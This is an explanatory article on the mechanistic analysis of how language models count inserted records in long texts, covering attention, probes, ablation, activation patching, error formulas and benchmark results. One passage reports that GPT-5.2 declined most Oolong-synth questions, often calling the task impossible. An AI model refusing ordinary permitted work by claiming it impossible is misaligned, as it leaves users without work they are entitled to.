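# Mechanistic analysis of long-context counting in language models

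## The counting task, the transformer and the meaning of a causal role

Long-context counting is the task of reporting how many items of a given kind occur in a long text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. To count, it has to find each item, keep track of how many it has found, and write the total. Models often get the total wrong, and the wrong answer alone does not show which step failed.

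Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers study counting with six kinds of test. They score the generated answers and train probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a quantity from the network's internal states. They also measure where the network's attention goes, remove components (ablation), copy internal states from one run into another (activation patching), and push states along a chosen direction (steering). These tests support different claims about a component, and an argument about counting can go wrong by taking evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

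### Ten records in ten thousand tokens

The running example comes from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They take about 10,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) and insert ten one-sentence records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." The city and score vary. After the passage, they ask the model how many records it contains. The correct answer is ten.

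Each inserted record is called a needle, and its tokens are its needle span. The running index at any point is the number of needles up to that point, so the fourth record has running index four wherever it appears in the essays.

A standard needle-in-a-haystack test requires one fact, such as Seoul's score, so the model passes if it finds one sentence. To count, the model must find every record and compute a total that the passage doesn't state, without counting any record twice. Retrieval and aggregation can therefore fail separately. Given ten records, a model may answer nine because it overlooked one, or because it found them all but made an error in the final count. Shan and colleagues also test two related tasks on ten-record passages. In one, the model must identify the *k*th record, which requires order but no total. In the other, some of the ten records concern flowers and the model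 must count only the city records, which adds a selection step.

Counting suits causal study because the experimenter builds the passage and so knows in advance the total, the position of each needle record and the running index at each one. Open-ended reasoning tasks don't come with such labels. The experimenter can also make a second version of the passage in which ordinary text of equal token length replaces one record or all ten. The essays and the position of every other token stay the same, so any difference between the two runs must come from the records.

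Despite these precautions, the count is still confounded with position in the text. The seventh needle always comes later than the third, so the running index rises with position. For their experiments on internal states, Shan and colleagues fix ten slots in each passage and fill the first *N*, so a passage with more records also has records further down. An internal state that tracked only position would therefore correlate with the count.

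### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, which is the most convenient view here. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and keeps one vector per token position throughout. Each layer changes these vectors only by computing an update and adding it. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Shan and colleagues experiment mainly on two open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, which has 36 layers, and Gemma-4-E4B from Google, which has 42.

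A layer contains two kinds of machinery. Its attention heads move information between positions, and its feed-forward block works on each position alone. An attention head at position $i$ computes, apart from a rescaling step,

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the four $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the current vector into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns every vector up to the current position into a key. The score is high when the query and key match well. The softmax function converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the information the head will copy from each position, and the output matrix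 $W_O$ writes the weighted mixture into the residual stream at position $i$.

The output is thus a weighted average, and an average is an awkward instrument for counting. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the needles and gives nothing to other tokens, and suppose every needle supplies the same vector $v$. The head then writes $v$ for three needles and $v$ for ten. The count can still get through if the needles supply different vectors, for instance because each already carries its own running index. It can also get through if the needles compete for attention with the rest of the text. Let each of $N$ needles score higher than each of $D$ ordinary tokens by a margin $m$. The total weight on the needles is then

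$$\frac{N}{N+De^{-m}},$$

a formula that Shan and colleagues use in its one-needle form. With $D=10{,}000$ and $e^m=1{,}000$ the total is 0.09 for one needle, 0.17 for two, 0.47 for nine and 0.50 for ten. It rises with the count, but the step from nine to ten is only about a third of the step from one to two. Trained heads need not work like this. The arithmetic does show that "the head attends to all the needles" leaves open how a number could come out of it.

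The feed-forward block multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Since it uses no other positions, information from a record can reach the position where the answer forms only through attention heads, either directly or through a token in between. Heads are therefore the natural candidates for a causal role in counting. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The state at the fourth of ten needles cannot reflect the six that follow, so it may carry the running index four but not the total ten. Because the full prompt states the counting task before the passage as well as asking the question after it, a tally could form while the model processes the passage.

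At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When Shan and colleagues ask for the number immediately, they supply the beginning of the answer, "Total:". The position from which the model then predicts the number is the answer query, and the residual vector at that position is the answer state. In Qwen3-8B, the final vector there is the sum of 1,189 terms: the starting vector, 36 feed-forward outputs and the outputs of 1,152 heads. One can calculate how much each term directly raises or lowers the logit of a given digit. A head can also affect that logit indirectly, because its output changes the input to all later layers.

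### A number at once, or a number after a trace

In Non-thinking mode, the model gives the number immediately. It produces the first digit in one forward pass, during which the attention heads at the answer query must collect the relevant information from the passage.

In Thinking mode, the same model first writes out its reasoning, often as a list of the records, such as "Seoul, 86; Beijing, 82". Each new token is added to the input before the model generates the next one, so the list becomes part of the input. Each record the model writes down is called a trace item. A counter state is an internal state that represents the running index, either at a needle or at a trace item. The answer query now comes after the trace, so it can draw on both the passage and the list. Across the twelve model comparisons by Shan and colleagues, models counted more accurately in Thinking mode, especially when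 there were many records.

The trace also makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. In Non-thinking mode, removing a head at the answer query disturbs one short answer, but removing it partway through a trace may change the next city on the list, and the model then builds on the altered text. A wrong total could come from the head's absence at the answer query or from an error many tokens earlier.

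### Six claims about one head

Take a single attention head and call it A. Six different statements about it could be true:

1. A attends to the needles.
2. The count can be read from what A writes.
3. A is necessary: without it the model no longer gives the right count.
4. A is sufficient to restore the answer: its normal output, placed in a run that lacks the records, brings the count back.
5. A mediates between the records and the answer: the records act on the answer through it.
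6. A's effect is specific to the count.

Published work has been criticized for conflating these. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would hold, and five treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support in itself. The ten papers were a deliberate selection and one person coded them, so the audit shows that this happens in prominent work but gives little evidence of how common it is.

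Attention is the easiest of the six to observe, since every run computes the weights. A head that places 90% of its weight on the needles deserves a closer look. But the weights only set the proportions in which the head mixes the vectors it copies. They do not show how large those vectors are, a limitation that Ferrando and colleagues highlight, or what they contain. Head A might carry city names to the answer query and contribute nothing to the total.

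Suppose a probe recovers the number ten from A's output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such a result on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which goes from association through intervention to counterfactuals. In their example, if the activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. In a long passage, text position could be that other concept. Ablation and patching reach the second rung, where the researcher changes a state and observes the effect on the output, usually averaged over a set of prompts. Establishing what the model would have answered on one particular passage where it said nine, had the state been different, requires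 evidence from the third rung.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a component *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. However, removal can mean several things. Setting A's output to zero also deletes anything else A carried, such as a signal that a numeral should come next, and it may give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is somewhat less disruptive. One can also insert the output that A produced on a twin passage without the records, which removes only what distinguishes the two passages. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends this last procedure, and describes a positive result as showing that the original activation was necessary *to maintain* the behaviour.

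The formal definition of sufficiency is stricter than the usual test of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The accompanying test copies the component's state from a clean run, on the original input, into a corrupted run, on an input whose relevant content the experimenter has changed, but the rest of the network stays active. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability techniques to non-experts, accordingly claims sufficiency only "in the target context". In counting tasks, a patch that restores the clean run's answer may also restore an error, because "clean" only means that the input is unmodified, and a Non-thinking model may well miscount an unmodified ten-record passage.

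The result also depends on where the patch is applied. Copying the clean answer state after the last layer should restore the clean answer almost by construction, because little computation remains except the unembedding. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", even though the circuit needs the head, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution.

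For head A to mediate the effect of the records on the answer, the records must change A, and that change must change the answer. Activation patching applies causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have taken under a different input. Head A may influence the answer only through a later head B, or it may influence the answer directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or dampens the effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two arrangements. Path patching can, because it lets A's changed output reach only one chosen downstream component. Shan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their account of Thinking mode. Their diagram of the pathway summarises separate local tests and does not establish one fully mediated chain on a common set of inputs.

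The claim that A is specific to counting most needs controls. If removing A turns ten into nine, A may have carried the count, or its removal may have made the model worse at everything. Ablating randomly chosen heads, the same number in each layer, shows roughly how much harm any removal does. If A carries only the count, patching in a state from another passage with the same count but different cities should not change the answer. If removing A harms the request for the *k*th record equally, A seems to be a head for finding records, and the count suffers as a result.

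A patch that moves the answer exactly as predicted may still transfer more than the count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the states they copy from one trace item to another carry both the progress of the count and the content of the record. Lin and Liu, who warn that "validation is not identification", describe a more troubling case from work by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. The successful patch therefore had not shown that the behaviour depended on that feature direction.

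### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and sufficient without being necessary. Adapted to the running example, each circuit has two heads, A and B, that work in parallel. Both feed a component C, and they affect the answer only through C. In the clean run, the passage has ten records and the model answers ten. In the corrupted run, ordinary text replaces all ten records.

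If heads A and B can each supply the count to C alone, ablating just one of them in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, and will see their effect only by ablating both. Copying A's clean output into the corrupted run gives C the count and restores the answer, ten, so A is sufficient to restore the answer even though it isn't necessary for maintaining it in the clean run.

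In the other circuit, C needs both A and B. Perhaps A supplies the positions of the records and B supplies the kind of record to count. Ablating either head destroys the answer. Copying only A's clean output into the corrupted run restores nothing, because B's output is still corrupted. A researcher who relied only on copying one component at a time would find C and miss both heads. Copying A and B together would restore the answer.

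Ordinary network parts can build such circuits. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when A and B deliver and 0 when they do not, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ is then an "or". Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ is an "and". The three discovery methods examined in that paper failed to identify both inputs to an "or". Trained models contain something close to an "or" in the form of backup heads, which become active when another head drops out but usually compensate for it only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which backup heads compensated for about 0.7 of the loss, so an ablation would still show roughly a third of the full effect.

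In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third case, the "adder", between "and" and "or": each input contributes a share, so removing one lowers the result without abolishing it. They argue that putting corrupted states into a clean run recovers all inputs of an "and" or an adder but not of an "or", while putting clean states into a corrupted run recovers all inputs of an "or" or an adder but not of an "and". Running both tests therefore distinguishes the three cases, at least if the tests are equally sensitive.

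For counting, the adder is a serious possibility and is easy to misread. Suppose A counts the first five of ten records and B counts the last five. Ablating A leaves an answer of five. Copying A's clean output into the corrupted run, where the answer was zero, also gives five. A researcher who scores only exact answers will record that the ablation destroyed the answer and the patch restored nothing, which is the pattern expected of an "and". If error is measured as a fraction of the true count, however, the ablation raises it from 0 to 50% and the patch lowers it from 100% to 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing metrics generally hide partial contributions, and there is little excuse for relying on them alone when the answers are numbers.

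The result depends just as much on the choice of corrupted passage. Changing the city names while keeping ten records will reveal components that carry names, while a component that only counts should not change. Replacing a single record isolates the difference between ten and nine. Replacing all ten produces the largest effect, but a component that detects only whether the passage contains any records would also pass the test.

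Of the six claims, mediation and specificity have no dedicated method. Testing mediation requires a patch and some control over the downstream path, while establishing specificity depends on the comparisons that accompany a test.

| Method | What the researcher does | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | Compares the written number with the true count | None of the six; establishes the behaviour to explain |
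| Probes | Trains a simple classifier or regression on internal states | The count can be read from a state |
| Attention-head scores | Adds up a head's attention weight on the needle spans | The head attends to the needles |
| Ablation | Sets a component's output to zero or to an average | The component is necessary; specific only by comparison with control removals |
| Activation patching | Copies a state from one run into another | Clean into corrupted: sufficient to restore. Corrupted into clean: necessary to maintain. With path patching: mediation |
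| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the residual stream | Changing that direction is sufficient to move the answer; specific if the count moves as intended and random directions fail to move it |

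## What generated answers reveal about the mechanism

The pattern of right and wrong answers across many passages helps narrow down which step failed, which a single wrong total cannot show. If a model overlooks records because the passage is long, accuracy should fall with length even when there are few records. If it finds the records but fails to keep an accurate count, accuracy should fall with the number of records even in a short passage.

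### A grid of counts and lengths

Separating the two requires varying the count $N$ and the passage length $L$ independently. Shan and colleagues use 14 counts between 1 and 20 and eight lengths between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination. They join essays from a pool of 154 in random order, draw $N$ cities from a list of 100, give each city a different score and insert the records at random sentence boundaries. They then adjust the amount of essay text until the passage has exactly $L$ tokens. Every model receives the same passages in both modes, so easier texts can't explain a difference in score between the modes.

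The prompt asks for a line consisting of "Total:" and an integer, and a reply is correct only if that integer equals $N$, so near misses get no credit. Replies without a readable total score zero and stay in the denominator. In the comparisons of length, replies that hit the output limit (64 tokens in Non-thinking mode and 4,096 in Thinking mode) also count as wrong. Excluding such replies would inflate the accuracy of a model that often gets stuck, but including them means that the score doesn't distinguish running out of tokens from miscounting.

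The 12 comparisons, run in two modes with 112 combinations and 30 passages, total 80,640 requests. The contrast between the modes is imperfect because they differ in other ways. The GLM and Ministral comparisons use a separately trained model for each mode rather than one model that can switch between them. Decoding also differs, since the model always outputs its most probable next token in Non-thinking mode but samples in Thinking mode.

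In Non-thinking mode, the models fail at large counts even in short contexts. At 1,000 tokens, less than two printed pages, median accuracy across the twelve comparisons is 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Each record is roughly 20 tokens long, so twenty records fill about 40% of the passage and are not hard to find.

Averaged over the grid, the gain from Thinking ranges from 28 points for the Ministral pair (from 50.1% to 78.1%) to 63 points for Qwen3-14B (from 35.5% to 98.6%). The gain can shrink on long passages. With five records, Thinking raises Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 37% to 100% at 1,000 tokens but only from 33% to 43% at 20,000, so length mainly hurts this model's answers after a trace. On the same five-record passages, Nemotron Nano v2-9B loses accuracy with length in both modes, from 40% to 3% for immediate answers and from 100% to 33% for answers after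 a trace.

### Two models of the errors

Shan and colleagues propose one formula for each mode. For Non-thinking, they suppose that the model forms a single noisy estimate of the total and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The estimate is

$$Z=N+\sigma N G,$$

where $G$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise when there is one record. The noise grows in proportion to the count, an assumption borrowed from models of numerical cognition. Rounding gives the right answer when $Z$ lies within half a unit of $N$, which means that $G$ must lie between $-1/(2\sigma N)$ and $1/(2\sigma N)$. The probability of that is

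$$p=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. Take $\sigma=0.05$. With ten records the noise has a standard deviation of half a unit, so the estimate rounds correctly whenever it falls within one standard deviation, or 68% of the time. With twenty records the standard deviation is a full unit and accuracy drops to 38%.

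For Thinking, they suppose that the model has to complete $N$ steps, each of which fails independently with probability $\gamma$. A further share of replies, $\alpha$, fails for reasons unrelated to the count. The total is right only if nothing fails:

$$p=(1-\alpha)(1-\gamma)^N.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\alpha=0$, accuracy is 90% for ten records and 82% for twenty. As long as $N\gamma$ is small, the error rate is close to $N\gamma$, so a slight rise in the failure rate per record on longer passages increases the error rate about twenty times as much with twenty records as with one. The formula also assumes that errors never cancel, but a model that skips Seoul and lists Beijing twice still gets the right total.

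| Records | Noisy estimate, σ = 0.05 | Independent steps, γ = 0.01 | Independent steps, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 68% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 38% | 82% | 36% |

A noisy estimate with $\sigma=0.05$ and a chain of steps with $\gamma=0.05$ give almost the same accuracy at twenty records, although the supposed mechanisms have nothing in common. Their accuracies differ more at small counts, where the noisy estimate is nearly always correct but the chain of steps already loses accuracy with every record. Passages with three or five records therefore distinguish the two better than passages with twenty.

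Shan and colleagues test the formulas by leaving out all passages with one count, fitting the parameters to the rest and predicting the accuracies for the passages left out. They repeat this for each of the 14 counts. They let $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ vary with length but hold $\alpha$ fixed. The median root-mean-square error across models is 3.6 points in Thinking mode and 15.2 in Non-thinking mode.

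The noisy-estimate formula does not fit the medians at 1,000 tokens. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.13 reproduces the 30% accuracy at ten records, but the formula then gives 80% at three records and 15% at twenty, where the models scored 100% and 0%, a steeper decline. Under the formula, doubling the count can at most halve the accuracy, because an unbiased estimate is still sometimes right by chance. A score of zero looks more like bias, such as regularly undercounting long lists, which the formula does not include.

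The better fit in Thinking mode also calls for some caution. Almost any formula fits closely when accuracy stays near its maximum. For Qwen3-14B, the typical error is only 2.3 points, but the formula explains just 29% of the variation in accuracy. The fit uses only final answers, so $\gamma$ reflects anything that gets worse as records are added, including double counting and traces that exceed the output limit, and is not a direct measure of retrieval failure. A good fit also doesn't show that the steps fail independently.

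### Past 20,000 tokens

The step formula predicted accuracy on longer passages poorly, though it should have carried over to them if it had captured the mechanism. Shan and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B at nine more lengths, from 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, using five curves for how failure per step might grow with length. Within the original grid, a straight line predicted omitted lengths better than a logarithmic curve in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But when they kept the parameters fitted up to 20,000 tokens and predicted the longer passages, even the straight line missed by 44.0 points for Qwen and 18.4 for Gemma. For Qwen, a constant equal to the average accuracy on the long passages would have come closer.

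The short passages provided little information for the fit. Up to 20,000 tokens, the two models' accuracy averages 98.0% and 98.8% in Thinking mode, so $\gamma$ is close to zero and its growth is barely visible. The published averages imply about 50% for Qwen and 78% for Gemma on the longer passages. Those passages also exceeded the 32,768 tokens for which Qwen's position encoding, the signal that tells attention how far apart two tokens are, was originally set up. The main test ran without YaRN, a method for extending that range. In an archived run with YaRN, Thinking had higher average accuracy than Non-thinking at every length. That run also used a different batch size, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

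Some results run against the overall trend. At 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3-32B is right 22 times out of 30 in Non-thinking mode and 14 times in Thinking mode. Of the 16 failures in Thinking mode, 12 used up all 4,096 tokens and four gave wrong totals. Nine of the 12 cut-off traces repeat phrases, and the other three keep listing years and scores, paragraph numbers or supposed records. Because the step formula has one $\alpha$ for all lengths, it can fit this many unfinished replies only by raising $\gamma$ at 100,000 tokens, whether or not the model had found the record.

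With twenty records in Non-thinking mode, Gemma-4-31B is right 0 times out of 30 at 5,000 tokens, 21 times at 8,000 and 0 times at 15,000. No formula in which accuracy declines steadily with length can produce this pattern, and Shan and colleagues do not identify its cause. One possible cause is a tendency to answer with a particular round number. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count repeated letters and found that badly wrong answers tend to be the same round numbers whatever the true count. If Gemma tended to answer "20" on passages of about 8,000 tokens, it would score well on twenty records without counting any better. Its answers to passages with fifteen and eighteen records would show whether this is the explanation, but accuracy scores do not include those answers.

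### Counting in other benchmarks

Twenty records are few by the standards of recent long-context benchmarks. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) fills the input with short texts from classification datasets and asks, for example, how many belong to each class or whether one class became more common after a certain date. In its synthetic half, Oolong-synth, nearly every line bears on the answer, so a model can't succeed by finding a few relevant lines. Most of the models tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, even though numerical answers get partial credit. An answer of $\hat y$ when the correct answer is $y$ scores $0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$, so nine in place of ten scores 0.75.

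RULER, an older benchmark with 13 tasks, extends the needle-in-a-haystack test to several needles, chains of variable assignments and word frequencies. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on RULER and Oolong-synth. As the input grew from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, the model's score stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 on RULER but fell from 0.72 to 0.48 on Oolong-synth. The individual scores are rough, since each length had only 65 RULER questions and 30 Oolong-synth questions, but the gap of nearly 50 points at 320,000 tokens is far too large to be due to chance. A model can evidently be close to perfect on RULER's mostly retrieval-based tasks and still fail to combine the information in a long text.

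Scores for newer systems depend heavily on the harness, a program that lets a model search the text, split it up or call itself on parts of it. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out, from 700 memos, the 15 whose claims conflict with the others. The model names exactly the right 15 in 44% of cases when it reads the memos directly, 10% with the OpenCode harness and 100% with mini-swe-agent. On Oolong-synth, the choice of harness made less difference to the same model's accuracy. According to *LCM* (2026), however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without a harness degrades steeply on Oolong beyond 65,000 tokens and scores below 20 points on the longest inputs, which run to a million tokens. That paper promotes its own harness, so a weak baseline helps its case, but the same model also gained 47 points at a million tokens with Claude Code, the rival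 harness in the comparison.

A model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Qwen3-14B, which averages 98.6% in Thinking mode on the grid of city records, scores 52 on Oolong-synth in *TrajLong* (2026). In the city task, a trace has room for twenty cities, and the model can copy each one without classifying it. In Oolong-synth, a complete list of hundreds or thousands of short texts may exceed the output limit before the model gets to the total. High accuracy on the city records is thus weak evidence of a general ability to aggregate.

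Dai and Fan, by contrast, remove everything that distinguishes one item from the next by giving models a row of identical letters separated by commas. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity is 50 items and the maximum is 627. Among the strong recent models, Claude Fable 5 reaches 317, Claude Opus 5 reaches 179 and GPT-5.6 Sol reaches only 96.

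Dai and Fan ran 77 models on this task with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Shan and colleagues found gains of 28 to 63 points when they made a similar comparison. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the text, as it can with "Seoul, 86" but not with the thirty-seventh "a". This fits well with the idea that a reasoning trace improves counting by letting the model look up one record at a time. However, the two studies used different models, prompts and input lengths, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

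Accuracy in Dai and Fan's task also collapses abruptly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% within a range of lengths equal to a tenth of the model's capacity. Under the noisy-estimate formula, the count would have to grow fivefold for the same fall, and under the formula with independent steps (with $\alpha=0$), it would have to grow sevenfold. Neither formula therefore describes the failure that occurs when a model loses count of identical letters.

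### Finding, adding and writing

A model that answers nine instead of ten may have overlooked a record, left one out of the tally, or represented ten internally but produced "9" in its last layers. An exact-match score gives zero for all three errors, and also for an empty answer.

Missing answers are visible in the text, so they are the easiest failures to separate from the others, and they can reverse a comparison between models. On Oolong-synth at 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. The later GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible, and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%, although GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, which may have been easier. At the same length, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned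 no answer in 64% of cases because it ran out of reasoning tokens. These missing answers don't show whether the models could find or add up the relevant lines.

For the remaining failures, removing one stage of the task shows how much accuracy recovers without it. Bertsch and colleagues removed classification by printing the correct label next to every text, and scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Mislabelling therefore accounts for little of the difficulty. The rest lies in picking out the relevant texts or adding them up, which the experiment does not separate.

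Removing the search helps much more. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models count every item in plain lists of up to 20, with an accuracy of 78% at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. These are not the models that scored a median of 0% on twenty scattered records, but Dai and Fan observed a similar contrast within single models. When they mixed the target item with distractors, the immediate answers of six open models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts far below each model's capacity for identical items. The models may have missed some targets, or telling targets from distractors may have disturbed the tally.

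When a count exceeds its capacity, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash often gives an answer that is exactly 100 too low. If the error arose while the model was writing a three-digit number, a different format should change it. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the count in English words and then as digits separated by spaces. The answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 with words, and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. The model evidently dropped the hundred before it wrote the final answer, though it could have done so in the written reasoning that comes first.

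In Thinking mode, the trace provides more evidence about an error than the final number alone. Suppose the correct count is ten. If the trace lists all ten cities but ends in "Total: 9", the model found the records and failed afterwards. If it lists only nine and ends in nine, the error occurred during the enumeration, but the text doesn't show the cause. Attention may have failed to reach the missing record, or the internal state that tracks progress may already have moved past it.

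## Probing: reading the count from internal states

Researchers use probes to examine a model's internal states at records it missed, because the written text can't show what those states held. They record the residual stream at chosen positions in many passages, label each vector with the correct count at that position, and fit a simple function that predicts the label from the vector. If the function also works on new passages, the vectors contain information about the count, although the model may not use it.

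### How the probes work

Shan and colleagues probe Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. In Non-thinking mode, they take one state at the last token of each needle, labeled with its running index, and one at the answer query, labeled with the total. Each random seed fixes the essays and ten slots for needles, and yields ten passages, one for each count from one to ten. Twenty seeds supply 200 passages with 1,100 needle ends for fitting, and ten other seeds supply 100 held-out passages with 550 needle ends. All ten passages from a seed stay on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise score well on a held-out passage by picking up features of essays it was fitted on.

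A state vector has thousands of coordinates, so an unrestricted linear function could fit 1,100 labels perfectly even if the labels were random. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of coordinates. It finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Shan and colleagues keep the first 16 components and rescale them to equal variance. Ridge regression then predicts the running index $k_i$ from the 16 numbers $z_i$ by choosing the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

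$$\sum_i (k_i-b-w\cdot z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder to fit noise in the sample. The usual score for a regression is $R^2$, one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels. Always guessing the average label scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Nearest-centroid classification uses the same 16 numbers but predicts a category. The researcher averages the states used for fitting separately for each running index from one to ten, which gives ten centroids. A new state gets the label of the closest centroid. Shan and colleagues compute the accuracy for each label and average the ten results, so guessing scores 10%.

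The count is easier to read from some layers than others, but picking the best layer on the held-out passages would inflate the score. The layer is therefore chosen by five-fold cross-validation within the fitting data, where each fifth of the seeds is predicted by a probe trained on the other four fifths. For the needle ends, this selects layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Gemma.

### A high R² with half the guesses wrong

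On the held-out needle ends, ridge regression reaches an $R^2$ of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma. But nearest-centroid classification finds the right running index in only 46% of cases for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, which suggests that individual records encode the count less clearly than the $R^2$ values alone would indicate.

The two results are compatible. Running index $k$ occurs only in passages with at least $k$ records, which is $11-k$ of the ten passages from each seed. Small indices are therefore common, and index $k$ makes up a share $(11-k)/55$ of the needle ends. The mean of this distribution is 4 and the mean square is 22, so the variance is $22-4^2=6$. An $R^2$ of 0.91 leaves 9% of that variance as mean squared error, or 0.54, and the typical error is its square root, 0.73. Rounding the prediction gives the right index only if the error is below one half. If the errors are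 Gaussian, the probability of that is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.73}\right)-1\approx 0.50.$$

For Gemma, the typical error is 1.02 and rounding gives the correct count 38% of the time. Both figures are near the measured accuracies. The match is only rough because rounding a regression's output is a different method, and the reported accuracy gives the rare tenth needle as much weight as the common first one.

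$R^2$ also overstates counting accuracy more as the range of counts grows. With up to 20 records per passage, the variance of the running index would be about 23. The same $R^2$ of 0.91 would then leave a typical error of 1.4, and rounding would give the correct index only 27% of the time. The probe could tell an early record from a late one, but it would be far too inaccurate to count them.

Plots of the centroids are misleading in a similar way. Three principal components capture 98.1% of the variance among Qwen's ten centroids and 97.5% among Gemma's, so a three-dimensional plot shows an orderly curve from one to ten. But ten points can vary in at most nine dimensions, and each centroid averages between 20 and 200 states, which removes most of the scatter. The individual states overlap heavily. In a separate test on ten passages per model, pushing states along a direction fitted by ridge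 regression did not reliably shift the answer.

### Neighbouring totals at the answer query

The total is somewhat easier to read at the answer query. In cross-validation, nearest-centroid accuracy peaks at 67.5% in layer 25 of Qwen and 57% in layer 36 of Gemma. To find out where the errors come from, Shan and colleagues define a relative noise for each pair of adjacent totals, $n$ and $n+1$. They take the direction from one class mean to the other in the fitting data and project the held-out answer states onto it. If $\mu_n$ and $s_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projected states with total $n$, the relative noise is

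$$\eta_n=\frac{\sqrt{(s_n^2+s_{n+1}^2)/2}}{|\mu_{n+1}-\mu_n|}.$$

The ratio $\eta$ compares the scatter within a total with the distance between totals. At $\eta=0.25$, the means lie four standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 2% of Gaussian states. At $\eta=2$, a halfway threshold misclassifies 40%.

The measurements show about this eightfold rise, whatever the starting level. From the two lowest pairs of totals to the two highest, relative noise grows by a factor of 7.9 in Qwen (95% interval 4.8 to 13.6) and 8.6 in Gemma (4.4 to 14.7), though these intervals are wide. Nearly all of the change comes from the class means moving closer together. At high totals, the distance between adjacent means is 6% of its low-total value in Qwen and 11% in Gemma, while the scatter changes by factors of only 0.65 and 1.25.

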